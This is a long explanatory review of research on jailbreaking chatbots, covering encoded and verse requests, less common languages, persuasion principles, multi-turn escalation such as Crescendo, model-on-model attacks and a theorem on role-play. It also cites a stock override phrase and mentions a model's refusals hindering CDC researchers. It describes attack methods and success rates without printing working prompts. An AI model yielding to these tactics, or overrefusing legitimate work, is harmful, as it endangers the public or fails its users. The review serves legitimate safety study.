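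GPT-3.5 withstood the encoded attacks because it couldn't read them. It gave an unclear reply to 91 per cent of the encoded requests and to 97 per cent of those in the strongest combination, and it couldn't answer the harmless question in these forms either. GPT-4 could read Base64, so it could also follow harmful instructions written in it. However, GPT-4 wasn't more vulnerable to every attack. AIM was less effective on it than on GPT-3.5, and another role-play prompt worked on 66 per cent of requests with GPT-3.5 but on none with GPT-4.

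These were early models, so the percentages don't describe current chatbots. The evidence for the explanations is also indirect, because Wei and colleagues couldn't see the companies' training data or inside the models. They inferred from the models' behaviour that safety training had left certain inputs out. This reasoning may be circular, since one can describe any successful jailbreak afterwards as something that training failed to cover. The explanations are more convincing when they predict which change to a prompt will matter, as they did with the inverted rules.

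### Verse and less common languages

Poetry is a good test of mismatched generalization, because language models understand verse but a developer might not think to write harmful requests in it. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 25 models from several companies. Hand-written poems succeeded 62 per cent of the time on average, and 1,200 existing harmful requests turned into verse with a standard prompt succeeded about 43 per cent of the time.

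The converted requests are the better evidence, although they succeeded less often than the handwritten poems. Someone who writes a poem by hand can keep improving it, and may change the request along the way. The researchers could compare each converted poem with its prose original, and they report success rates up to 18 times higher for verse. Where the ratio was that large, the prose requests must have succeeded less than 6 per cent of the time, since 18 times 6 per cent is more than 100.

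*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) connects these results to Wei and colleagues' explanation that safeguards developers built around instructional prose don't carry over to other styles. It also notes that the poetry study was a preprint and not yet peer reviewed. Wei and colleagues also had a method called "poems", but it asked for several harmless poems along with a prose answer to the harmful request. It worked on only 12 per cent of requests with GPT-4.

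Languages with little text online leave a similar gap. A model may learn enough of such a language in pretraining to follow a request, while nearly all the refusals it was trained on were in English or a few other major languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested 18 languages, sorted into four tiers by how much text is available. In every model, safety changed sharply between the second and third tiers. Besides ordinary translation, the paper tested mixing languages, writing a language in a different script and imitating the stilted style of a literal translation. Each method had its own pattern of success, so testing translation alone could miss weaknesses.

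Ifebi and colleagues also looked inside the models and concluded that the ability to refuse was intact in the less common languages, but harmful requests didn't trigger it. This is close to what mismatched generalization predicts, and it is more direct evidence than Wei and colleagues could get from companies' private models.

Results in these languages are easy to misread, though. A model that writes a language badly may give a garbled reply that is neither a refusal nor useful. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that refusal tests often don't distinguish poor grammar from a safety failure. It avoids the problem by giving the model a fixed choice of answers and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

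The same difficulty affects the 2023 results, because Wei and colleagues didn't score harmful answers for accuracy. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), which compares attacks on models before and after additional training meant to weaken their safeguards, used a score that accounts for answer quality. Many of the attacks based on mismatched generalization scored much lower than their refusal rates would suggest. These attacks used ciphers and less common languages, which probably made the answers worse. Wei and colleagues' count of successful encoded attacks may therefore overstate how much usable help an attacker would have got. *Jailbreak-Tuning* adds that these attacks could become more dangerous as models get better at the languages and encodings involved.

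### Training on some gaps doesn't close the others

A developer who learns of a gap can add examples of it to the safety training. This often stops that particular attack but may not stop related ones. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with prompts that break off partway through a harmful text and leave the model to continue it. The researchers trained a model to refuse three kinds of incomplete prompt. Most of the other kinds then succeeded more often, which suggests that the model had learned to recognise surface patterns rather than the harm common to all the prompts.

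The training also helped more with complete prompts than with the incomplete ones it was aimed at. The researchers attribute this to conflicting goals, since pretraining favours continuing an unfinished text coherently, which a sudden refusal doesn't do. When they trained Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to refuse abruptly, it produced harmful expressions more often. Both explanations seem to apply in this experiment, in that the model hadn't learned to refuse the kinds of prompt it wasn't trained on, and the form of the prompt made refusing harder to learn.

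In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026), Shida, Imai and Kansa of the company Aladdin Security tested an attack on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download. The attack combined a lesson that sets good answers beside bad ones, an expert role for the model and a demand that it rate its own answer. They tried ten prompts in each of seven categories of harm, including malware, fraud and weapons.

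The lesson alone worked in one of seven categories (14.3 per cent), and the expert role and self-rating together worked in three. The lesson and self-rating together worked in five (71.4 per cent), and adding the expert role did not raise that number.

Each category moves the result by 14.3 points, so these percentages are less precise than they look. The paper doesn't explain how many of a category's ten prompts had to succeed before it counted, and it gives no results for the expert role or the self-rating alone. Still, the results are some evidence that Wei and colleagues' finding about combinations holds for a much newer model with more elaborate safety training.

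Shida and colleagues see their results as support for mismatched generalization, meaning that the model had learned to handle each element but not the combination. They also suggest that the extra tasks use up its capacity to reason about safety, but they didn't test this separately, for example by adding equally demanding tasks unrelated to the harmful request. Competing objectives could also explain part of the result, since a request for teaching material gives the model a reason to help, and a demand for a self-rating adds an instruction that a plain refusal wouldn't fulfill.

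### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models trained on more data wouldn't solve these problems on their own. More data doesn't guarantee that safety training will extend as far as a model's other abilities, and each new ability can give users another way around that training. One example was ROT13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet. GPT-4 often misread it, so most of the replies were unclear, but Wei and colleagues expected that a later model might read it well.

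They concluded that developers need "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A simple filter that can't decode Base64 will miss harmful requests and answers written in it. Human reviewers have the same difficulty. But an attacker can use the model's full abilities. The researchers demonstrated this by having GPT-4 pick out the sensitive words in a request so that they could disguise them. The method worked on 34 per cent of requests with GPT-4 and on 59 per cent with Claude v1.3.

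A filter seems to need the same capabilities as the model it protects, but that can't be enough. GPT-4's refusals came from the same model that could read Base64, yet they didn't reliably extend to encoded requests. Developers also have to make sure that a safety mechanism uses its abilities to check for harm in every form of input the model can understand.

Wei and colleagues argued that scale is even less likely to fix competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what training rewards. They pointed to the objective used for InstructGPT, which combines the penalty for moving away from the starting model with a reward for continuing to predict ordinary text well. Safety training itself therefore involves a trade-off between safety and pretraining. The penalty may not be the main cause, since it had little effect in Anthropic's early work, and removing it would leave the conflict between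 refusing and following instructions. Wei and colleagues suggested that a full solution might require developers to bring human values into pretraining rather than add them afterwards.

### Millière's argument that the weakness comes with the usefulness

Millière argued in 2023 that jailbreaks depend on the same ability that makes language models useful. This ability, called in-context learning, is picking up a task from the prompt. If the prompt gives a few English sentences with their French translations and then one more English sentence, a large enough base model will translate it, with no special training for translation and no change to its parameters. In-context learning lets one model do thousands of different jobs.

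He then argues that learning from a prompt resembles further training. Some researchers have found signs that a model processing examples makes adjustments similar to the error-reducing ones of training, except that the effect lasts only as long as the prompt. Further training can easily undo safety tuning. Millière cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which training on 100 harmful questions and answers was enough to make a model break its rules in more than 99 per cent of tests. If a prompt can act like training, it should be able to undo safety tuning too, and prompts that contain a few examples of harmful answers do have this effect.

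This works only if harmful abilities survive safety tuning. Millière argues that they do, though tuning makes them harder to reach. Tuning changes which task the model infers it should perform, and a prompt can reverse that change. For attacks that contain no examples, he suggests more tentatively that describing a character may be enough, because the model has learned how different kinds of people write.

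Finally, he argues that the norms of safety tuning conflict. Developers want a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, but refusing is unhelpful, and withholding dangerous knowledge can be less than honest. An attacker can exploit this by inventing a situation in which a refusal seems unkind, so that the model's training to be considerate makes it more likely to comply.

Millière concludes that developers can't robustly restrict a model's ability to follow instructions without making it less useful. He adds that the problem grows as models accept longer prompts, which have room for more examples and more elaborate stories. Claude v1.3 offers some support for the trade-off, since it resisted harmful role-play but also failed to answer harmless questions during role-play.

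The comparison between prompts and training is the least certain step in Millière's argument. As he acknowledges, much of the research behind it used very small models and simplifying assumptions. But his argument doesn't depend heavily on the comparison. It requires only that a prompt can bring back behaviour that safety tuning had made rare, and every successful jailbreak shows this.

The step to the conclusion has a larger gap, because two activities can rely on the same ability and still be separable. A pharmacist uses the same skill to read genuine and forged prescriptions, but can still refuse to fill the forged ones. To show that tuning can't separate good uses of context from bad ones, Millière would have to show that a model can't learn to tell them apart.

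### Learning whose instructions come first

One reply to Millière is that a model can learn which instructions take priority. Developers can train it to put their rules above the operator's, and the operator's above the user's. The model could then still learn from whatever the user writes, but nothing the user wrote would cancel a rule set by the developers or the operator.

This reply is strong when the instructions openly contradict each other. If a user tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its previous instructions, a model that reliably recognises which instructions take priority has a clear reason to disregard the user's. But many jailbreaks, such as encoded requests or requests in verse, contain no competing command. The model has to recognise that one of its rules applies to the request, and if it fails to, knowing which rule takes priority doesn't help.

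OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b to rank instructions in this way, and Shida and colleagues still got harmful answers in five of their seven categories. They argue that such training prepares a model for contradictions, but that the elements of their attack didn't contradict the model's instructions. Results from one small model show that this kind of training sometimes fails, but they can't show that failure is inevitable. The reply therefore weakens Millière's claim that the trade-off is built in, but developers still face much of the practical problem.

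Millière's view has since moved in this direction. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), he compares jailbreaks with the tricks fraudsters play on employees, such as posing as a colleague with an urgent deadline. People sometimes fall for these tricks, especially when tired or in a hurry, but he argues that they resist better than language models because they can stop and weigh the duties involved. If so, the ability to follow instructions can coexist with the ability to resist manipulation, and his earlier conclusion looks too strong.

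He now blames preference training for giving models shallow habits. When two habits conflict, the wording of the prompt determines which wins, and the model does not consider which matters more. He therefore opposes trying to erase dangerous knowledge from models, since much of it has good uses and a model may need it to recognise a harmful request. He would prefer to add the ability to reason about conflicts between norms.

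Millière rejects the objection that models fall for these stories simply because they don't notice how absurd they are, pointing out that some successful stories are plausible. A student might really need to practise arguing for a hateful position in a debate, and the request would still set helpfulness against harmlessness. Models can also identify a far-fetched story when asked about it directly, so they have the relevant knowledge but don't use it when they decide whether to help.

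Millière also claims that attacks on conflicting norms are by far the most effective kind. Wei and colleagues' results don't clearly support this. On Claude v1.3, the eager opening never worked and rules against refusing worked on 16 per cent of requests, while disguising sensitive words worked on 59 per cent. AIM did much better than any encoding on GPT-4, but it combines several techniques. These results come from tests of early models on 32 requests, so they don't show which weakness matters more today.

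Millière looked for signs of better reasoning in models that write out their thoughts before answering. He tried several attacks on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning but gave the harmful answer anyway. In other cases it refused in its final answer but had already written out the forbidden information while deciding whether to refuse. These were selected examples, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

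He is more hopeful about OpenAI's method of training its o1 model to reason about the company's written safety policies before answering. According to OpenAI's initial results, o1 gave fewer harmful answers and also refused fewer legitimate requests. That is hard to reconcile with a strict trade-off between safety and usefulness, in which improving one should have worsened the other. But o1 was still far from robust. On StrongREJECT, a standard set of jailbreak tests, the most effective techniques got past it 28 per cent of the time.

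## Persuasion, flattery and gradual pressure

Chatbots often give way to the same pressures as people do, such as a senior colleague's authority, a compliment, a good cause or a run of small favours. These tactics differ from tricks such as encoding a request in Base64, which would not persuade a person. Researchers have tried persuasion techniques from social psychology on language models, and have spread harmful requests over several messages, each mild enough to answer. Their results help to test the tempting explanation that jailbreaks work because chatbots are too polite to say no.

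### Forty persuasion techniques

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) listed 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing. The list includes logical argument, endorsement by an authority, compliments, time pressure, threats and lies about who is asking. They trained a copy of GPT-3.5 to rewrite any harmful request using whichever technique they named. GPT-4 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a success.

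The researchers first tried every technique on GPT-3.5, using 42 requests from 14 categories of harm and 20 rewordings for each request and technique, for a total of 33,600 prompts. GPT-3.5 blocked the plain requests, but some rewordings got through in every category. Logical argument and endorsement by an authority were among the most effective techniques, succeeding more than 60 per cent of the time in some categories, while threats were less effective. The best technique also depended on the subject. Logical argument worked well on requests for unauthorised legal advice but less well on political campaigning, so a developer couldn't solve the problem by teaching a model to distrust one or two techniques.

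In a second experiment, the researchers retrained the rewriting model on 230 prompts that had worked, then tested it on 50 standard harmful requests. In each trial, they tried the 40 techniques on a request one at a time, each in a new conversation, until one succeeded. Within ten trials, they got harmful answers to at least 92 per cent of the requests from each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta. Ten trials allow up to 400 attempts per request, so this rate applies to a very persistent attacker.

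After three trials the rates were 68 per cent on Llama 2, 86 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 88 per cent on GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they understand persuasion better, although by this stage the two OpenAI models were only one request apart. Two early Claude models gave no harmful answers in three trials. The researchers wondered whether Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training explained this, but they could not test it.

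The experiment also did not test rewordings of similar length without the persuasion. In one published example, the rewritten prompt about explosives was only a request for a general description of the chemistry. Some of the success may therefore have come from milder or less familiar wording.

### The same request with and without persuasion

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, made that comparison. One of them was Robert Cialdini, the psychologist known for seven principles of persuasion:

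- authority, or deferring to experts
- commitment, or staying consistent with what one has already agreed to
- liking, which people often win through praise
- reciprocity, or returning a favour
- scarcity, such as a deadline
- social proof, or doing what others do
- unity, or helping members of one's own group

The researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to insult the user and to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. It often refused both requests. For each principle of persuasion, they wrote two prompts that matched in length, tone and context. In one authority prompt, for example, the user said that a famous AI developer had promised the model would help, while in the other the promise came from someone who knew nothing about AI. The researchers ran each prompt 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations, and used a language model to judge whether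 GPT-4o mini complied.

In May 2026 they published a larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. In 126,000 conversations, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering, how to make six regulated substances. They had chosen substances that the models helped with only some of the time, so the results don't show how often these models refuse drug requests in general. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the models complied, first without the principle and then with it.

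| Principle | GPT-4o mini, insult | GPT-4o mini, lidocaine | Three newer models, six substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32 → 72 | 5 → 95 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment | 19 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking | 28 → 50 | 100 → 100 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity | 12 → 23 | 85 → 92 | 24 → 31 |
| Scarcity | 13 → 85 | 48 → 77 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof | 90 → 96 | 1 → 18 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity | 2 → 47 | 30 → 54 | 23 → 45 |
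| All seven | 28 → 67 | 39 → 77 | 35 → 51 |

Across both requests, persuasion raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33 to 72 per cent. But even without persuasion, the model explained how to make lidocaine in anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent of conversations, depending on the wording of the prompt. A model this sensitive to wording may react to something in a prompt other than the persuasion principle it is meant to test. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results.

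Persuasion had a smaller effect in a wider test with three other insults and two other drugs, raising compliance by 28 percentage points instead of 39. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, it raised compliance in only about half the cases, because in the rest the model already almost always complied or almost always refused.

The 2026 results show a smaller effect but are more convincing. Persuasion raised compliance by an average of 16 points. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant, so a quirk of one company's training or one pair of prompts is unlikely to explain the result. Meincke and colleagues attribute the drop since 2025 to the newer models' reasoning and to harder requests. The models' reasoning sometimes identified the tactic, and in one case it described the user as trying to "butter me up".

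Commitment had the largest effect in both studies. The user first made a milder request of the same kind and, once the model granted it, made the real one. People may go along with this because they want to seem consistent. The effect doesn't require that motive in a model, because a full answer to a very similar question earlier in the conversation is enough to make another full answer more likely.

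### Models that persuade other models

Attackers can now have a reasoning model do the persuading for them. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a system prompt that told them to get a harmful answer out of another chatbot and suggested ways to do it. The models planned and ran the ten-turn conversations on their own. The study covered nine target models and 70 harmful requests. Three models, two of which were also targets, scored the answers from 0 to 5. Only a 5, meaning instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow, counted as a success.

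The headline success rate of 97 per cent is the share of requests (68 of 70) that worked in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, so it is a poor guide to any single pairing. At least one attacker succeeded on 90 per cent of the requests with DeepSeek-V3, 61 per cent with GPT-4o and 3 per cent (two requests) with Claude 4 Sonnet. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even DeepSeek-V3 gave the most harmful kind of answer to only three of them. The conversations clearly made a large difference, although the three judges agreed only moderately on the scores.

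As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with at least one target on 90 per cent of the requests, whereas Qwen3 235B managed 13 per cent. Qwen3 tended to explain its strategy to the model it was trying to persuade, which then refused. Sometimes it got its role wrong and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

The attackers used flattery or friendly talk in about 85 per cent of cases, and claimed an educational or research purpose in 69 per cent. These figures don't measure how well the techniques worked. Hagendorff and colleagues add that the system prompt had suggested most of the techniques, so the attackers' frequent use of flattery isn't evidence that they had found it effective.

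### Small steps and the model's own answers

In Wei and colleagues' example, a user asks what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. A user who expects a refusal could instead ask what the posts are made of, then how road crews replace damaged ones, and then what equipment the crews carry. Each question has an ordinary answer, and many people might ask it for ordinary reasons. The user's purpose becomes clear only when someone considers the questions together.

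In *Speak Out of Turn*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024) split 520 harmful requests into milder questions, usually two or three, and put them to five chatbots one at a time. They then asked each chatbot to combine or reverse its answers. When the questions were written by hand, GPT-4, acting as judge, rated 39 per cent of its own conversations and 81 per cent of Gemini Pro's as harmful.

When the researchers put all the questions into a single message, the rates fell to about 10 per cent for GPT-4 and 22 per cent for Gemini Pro, so the attack depended on the separate turns as well as the milder questions. They see this as a case of mismatched generalization, because developers did much of their safety training on single exchanges or on conversations that kept to one topic.

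It is less certain how often the attack worked. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, rated only 9 per cent of the GPT-4 conversations and 20 per cent of the Gemini Pro conversations as harmful. Zhou and colleagues thought GPT-4 was better at noticing harm spread across a conversation, but acknowledged that the final answers sometimes lacked detail.

An attacker can also use what the chatbot has already written. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes a version of this called Crescendo. The attacker starts with a general question on the subject, then asks for a little more each time by referring to the chatbot's previous reply. The Microsoft researchers reported high success rates on all the systems they tried, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Anthropic's chatbot. They also built a program that automated the whole attack.

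The earlier replies help partly because the user no longer has to write anything harmful. The paper's title is an example of a possible final message. It contains nothing for a filter to catch, because "that" refers to text the chatbot wrote.

Gradual pressure also works because the chatbot's own replies act as precedent. It predicts each answer from the whole conversation, so after it has gone along with four requests, a fifth helpful answer is the most natural continuation. A refusal would break the pattern, much as it would if the reply had begun with an eager phrase. According to *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), Crescendo relies on the weight that models give to recent text, especially their own, and works less well on models that keep little of the conversation. Whatever its purpose, Microsoft's five-turn limit on Bing Chat would have made this sort of attack harder.

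### Cisco's tests

Much of the recent evidence on multi-turn attacks comes from Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI Defense, a product for testing and protecting AI systems, so it gains when customers believe a model's own safeguards aren't enough. In November 2025 it used AI Defense to test eight open-weight models. Multi-turn attacks were two to ten times as successful as single prompts, according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025). Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* gives success rates for the multi-turn attacks from about 26 per cent, on a very small Google model, to about 93 per cent.

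Cisco then tested 15 models whose parameters aren't public. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports the success rates of 30,090 single-prompt attacks and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table shows some of these rates as percentages.

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34 | 88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 | 73 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24 | 43 |
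| Amazon Nova Lite | 64 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 11 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34 | 8 |

Models that resisted single prompts didn't always resist attacks over several turns. GPT-5.4 seemed almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded against it more than twice as often. Extra turns didn't always help the attacker, since all three of Amazon's Nova models resisted much better in conversation. The multi-turn attacker also reworded requests after a refusal and adopted characters, so the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. Conley and Chang say they meant to compare models, not to establish causes.

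The five multi-turn strategies had fairly similar success rates across all 15 models, from 20 per cent for gradual escalation of the Crescendo type to 30 per cent for role-play. Success rates varied far more between models, by about 80 percentage points or more for every strategy. Crescendo seemed to work nearly everywhere in 2024 but no longer did by 2026, though the two tests used different requests and scoring methods.

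Cisco tested the models without the system prompts and filters that companies add to their products. It chose many of the prompts because they were difficult, and their topics ranged from murder to the misuse of brand names. So the rates don't describe what an ordinary ChatGPT user would encounter, and they aren't specific to weapons advice.

That July, news reports blurred this distinction. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Cisco researchers had gradually steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into giving potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons within five turns. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* summarises the investigation without giving a success rate, but the headline of Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026), on the technology site The Next Web, adds that success rates "hit 88%".

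That number matches the highest rate in Cisco's May report and almost certainly comes from there. If so, it is the rate for attacks on all sorts of subjects against Grok with its reasoning switched off, and Grok isn't one of the three chatbots in the July story. The July test shows that people who attack chatbots for a living could get past the safeguards of three major products in a few messages, but it doesn't show how often they failed.

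OpenAI found in its own tests that ChatGPT could lose track of its refusal rules in long conversations, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, which draws on the same investigation. The company told the *Journal* that its safeguards had since become "significantly stronger".

### Whether courtesy is the weakness

Some evidence suggests that chatbots give way because their developers train them to please. Preference training rewards the answers that judges like, and people tend to like agreement. Anthropic researchers found in 2022 that this training made models more likely to repeat a user's opinion back. A year later they found that human judges sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a true one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that praised users extravagantly and endorsed dangerous decisions. OpenAI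 blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that abandons a correct answer because the user objects might well abandon a refusal for the same reason.

Politeness does not seem to be the main reason chatbots can be manipulated. Praise, which should work especially well on a polite chatbot, was one of the two weakest principles in Meincke and colleagues' 2026 study, where it added 7 points. Chatbots with similar manners also differ widely in how easily they are manipulated. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 are both courteous in ordinary use, but Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers did 30 times as well against DeepSeek-V3. Switching on reasoning alone halved the success of Cisco's multi-turn attacks on Grok.

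The same safety tuning that makes a chatbot courteous also produces most of its refusals. Base models, which lack this tuning, refuse almost nothing, so removing it would not make a chatbot firmer, contrary to what the explanation implies.

The narrower claim still holds that rewards for helpfulness and agreement work against refusal, and that strengthening only those rewards can make a model easier to manipulate. Anthropic's early models trained only for helpfulness are consistent with this, as is the experiment that retrained models to be warmer, though that experiment tested accuracy. None of the persuasion studies measured sycophancy, so they can't show whether the most sycophantic models are also the easiest to jailbreak.

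### Imitating the way people respond

A different explanation is that models have learned from human writing how people respond to pressure. In books and online conversations, people defer to experts, return favours and help their relatives. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which classifies jailbreaks, holds that models pick up these patterns of influence along with the language. Meincke and colleagues think this explanation is the most plausible, with human feedback later reinforcing the patterns, but they aren't certain.

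If the models are imitating human writing, a social cue should work even when it gives them no good reason to help. Across all the unity prompts, the cue raised compliance from 23 to 45 per cent. In one pair of these prompts, either a stranger or the user's sister asked how to make a substance, a difference that has no bearing on whether the instructions are safe to give out. The effect also appeared in models from different companies, which imitation would predict because they all learn from much the same human writing.

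But imitation can't easily explain how strong the effect was in 2025. Meincke and colleagues note that it was about ten times as large as is typical in experiments on people. A model that merely copied human behaviour should show an effect of about the same size as humans do. GPT-4o mini's sensitivity to wording may account for some of the difference.

The persuasion experiments described here all used safety-tuned models. A better test would use base models, which haven't been trained to please. Base models don't refuse requests, but researchers could have them continue a written dialogue and check whether the same cues make a reluctant character more likely to agree. The cues should have this effect if imitation is the cause.

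### Claims that a model cannot check

Some persuasion gives the model relevant information. If a user says she is a nurse and asks how much of a drug would be fatal, her job is a good reason to answer, and most people who say this are telling the truth. Taking the claim into account isn't a sign of weakness or imitation. The model makes a mistake only when the claim is false, which it usually can't check.

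This explanation predicts that claims about expertise or purpose will work better than cues with no bearing on whether to help. Zeng and colleagues' results point that way, with logical argument and authority near the top and threats lower down. The spies who told Claude it was doing defensive security tests relied on such a claim. But the explanation doesn't cover the sister example or the effect of commitment, where the user gives no reason at all. The evidence therefore favours a mixture of explanations. Stated purposes work because they are usually good evidence about whether to help, kinship and similar cues work because models have learned how people respond to them, and models' tendency to be helpful makes both more effective.

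How much a claim should count depends on who makes it. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{claim})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{claim} \mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

where "harmful" and "honest" describe the user's purpose. Suppose that one user in 1,000 who asks a certain question means harm, and that 10 per cent of the honest ones mention a relevant job. If only 1 per cent of the harmful users pretend to have such a job, hearing the claim should reassure the model, since the odds of harm fall to about one in 10,000. But the claim costs nothing to make. Once every harmful user has learned to make it, the odds rise to about one in 100, and the claim has become a reason for suspicion.

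Even then, 99 out of 100 people who make the claim are honest. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why developers can't solve the problem by telling a model to ignore what users say about themselves. Helping 99 nurses with a question about drug doses may well be worth the risk of helping one poisoner, but if the question is how to make a pathogen more dangerous, answering one malicious user could do more harm than answering all the honest ones does good.

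Anthropic's caution about such questions can get in the way of legitimate work. Digital Trends reported that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The researchers had about as good a reason to ask as anyone could have, but someone else could have falsely given the same reason.

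## Role-play and the other characters a model can play

The idea that chatbots imitate people's responses to pressure is part of a broader explanation of jailbreaks. A base model learns from the writing of scientists, novelists, salespeople and bullies, and it can continue a text in any of their voices. Safety tuning makes the voice of a courteous assistant the default. If the other voices are still available, a role-play prompt such as DAN only has to elicit one of them.

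Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how a prompt affects which character a model writes as. A base model asked a factual question may reply with a common misconception, because people on the internet also answer questions wrongly. The answers should improve if the prompt first introduces Alice, who is clever and honest, and then has Bob ask her the question. But too much praise for Alice makes the answers worse. A character with an IQ of 9,000 probably comes from fiction, where supposed geniuses often make stupid mistakes, so the model is likely to write a stupid mistake for her. Nardo gives no measurements, but the reasoning fits how a base model works.

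On this view, safety tuning acts like a permanent and very convincing description of Alice, but a user can still write a prompt that points to a different character.

### The mixture theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this picture into a theorem. They choose a kind of behaviour, such as politeness, and assume that every sentence has a score for it between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). Then they write the model as a mixture of two parts:

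$$P = \alpha\,P_{-} + (1-\alpha)\,P_{+}$$

Here P is the probability the model gives to a stretch of text, P₋ is an ill-behaved part and P₊ is a well-behaved one. α is the prior weight of the ill-behaved part, meaning its share before anyone has entered a prompt. It is as if each text came from one of two writers, and the rude one wrote one in a million.

A prompt changes these weights, because some texts are much more typical of one writer than of the other. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the bad part is writing after a prompt s are

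$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_{-}(s)}{P_{+}(s)}$$

The second number in the theorem, β, measures how strongly each sentence tells the two parts apart. It is a lower limit on the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that P₋ and P₊ give to the next sentence, when the text comes from P₋. With β at 1, a typical sentence from the bad part multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. After n such sentences the logarithm of the odds is roughly βn − log(1/α), so the odds are even when

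$$n \approx \frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\beta}$$

When β is 1, about 14 sentences are enough if α is one in a million, and about 21 if α is one in a billion. So if training makes the bad part a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs only seven more sentences.

The full theorem asks for more than even odds. Suppose that the bad part's average score is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Then some prompt brings the whole model's average score to within ε of γ or lower, and its length in sentences is

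$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

In the one-in-a-million example, setting ε at 0.1 raises the length from 14 sentences to 18.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common precautions. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour helps, but the prompt needed to overcome it grows only in proportion to the system prompt's length. Generating many answers and keeping the best-behaved one helps even less. Choosing from 100 answers lengthens the required prompt by log(100)/β, or about five sentences when β is 1.

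The attacker has to write more in a conversation, because the model's early replies probably come from the good part and count as evidence for it. A refusal makes further refusals more likely, the reverse of what happens in a Crescendo attack.

### Whether the premises hold

Any model can be written as a mixture in endless ways, such as by grouping the sources of its training text into good and bad ones. The theorem applies only if there is a division in which one part behaves badly after every possible prompt, and a small chance of bad behaviour doesn't guarantee that such a part exists. For example, a chatbot might be rude in one sentence out of a million, at random, whatever came before. A prompt containing 100 rude sentences would not make its next sentence any more likely to be rude, so the theorem would not apply to it.

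Real chatbots are not like this, since they tend to continue the patterns in their prompts. But the example shows that a developer could solve the problem by stopping one lapse from making the next more likely, without making lapses impossible. Wolf and colleagues found that Llama models represent examples of good and bad behaviour in separate clusters. This fits their account, but they leave the question of how real models divide to later research.

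They also tested whether the parts can be told apart, using Meta's small Llama 2 13B Chat model. Nobody can extract the bad part of a model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used it as a stand-in. They estimated β at about 20, meaning a typical sentence multiplied the odds by hundreds of millions. Their fitted values predicted that the original model would turn disagreeable after about three sentences of the copy's text, and it did so at roughly that point. The estimates of α in these experiments ranged from about one in 66 million to one in 10 trillion.

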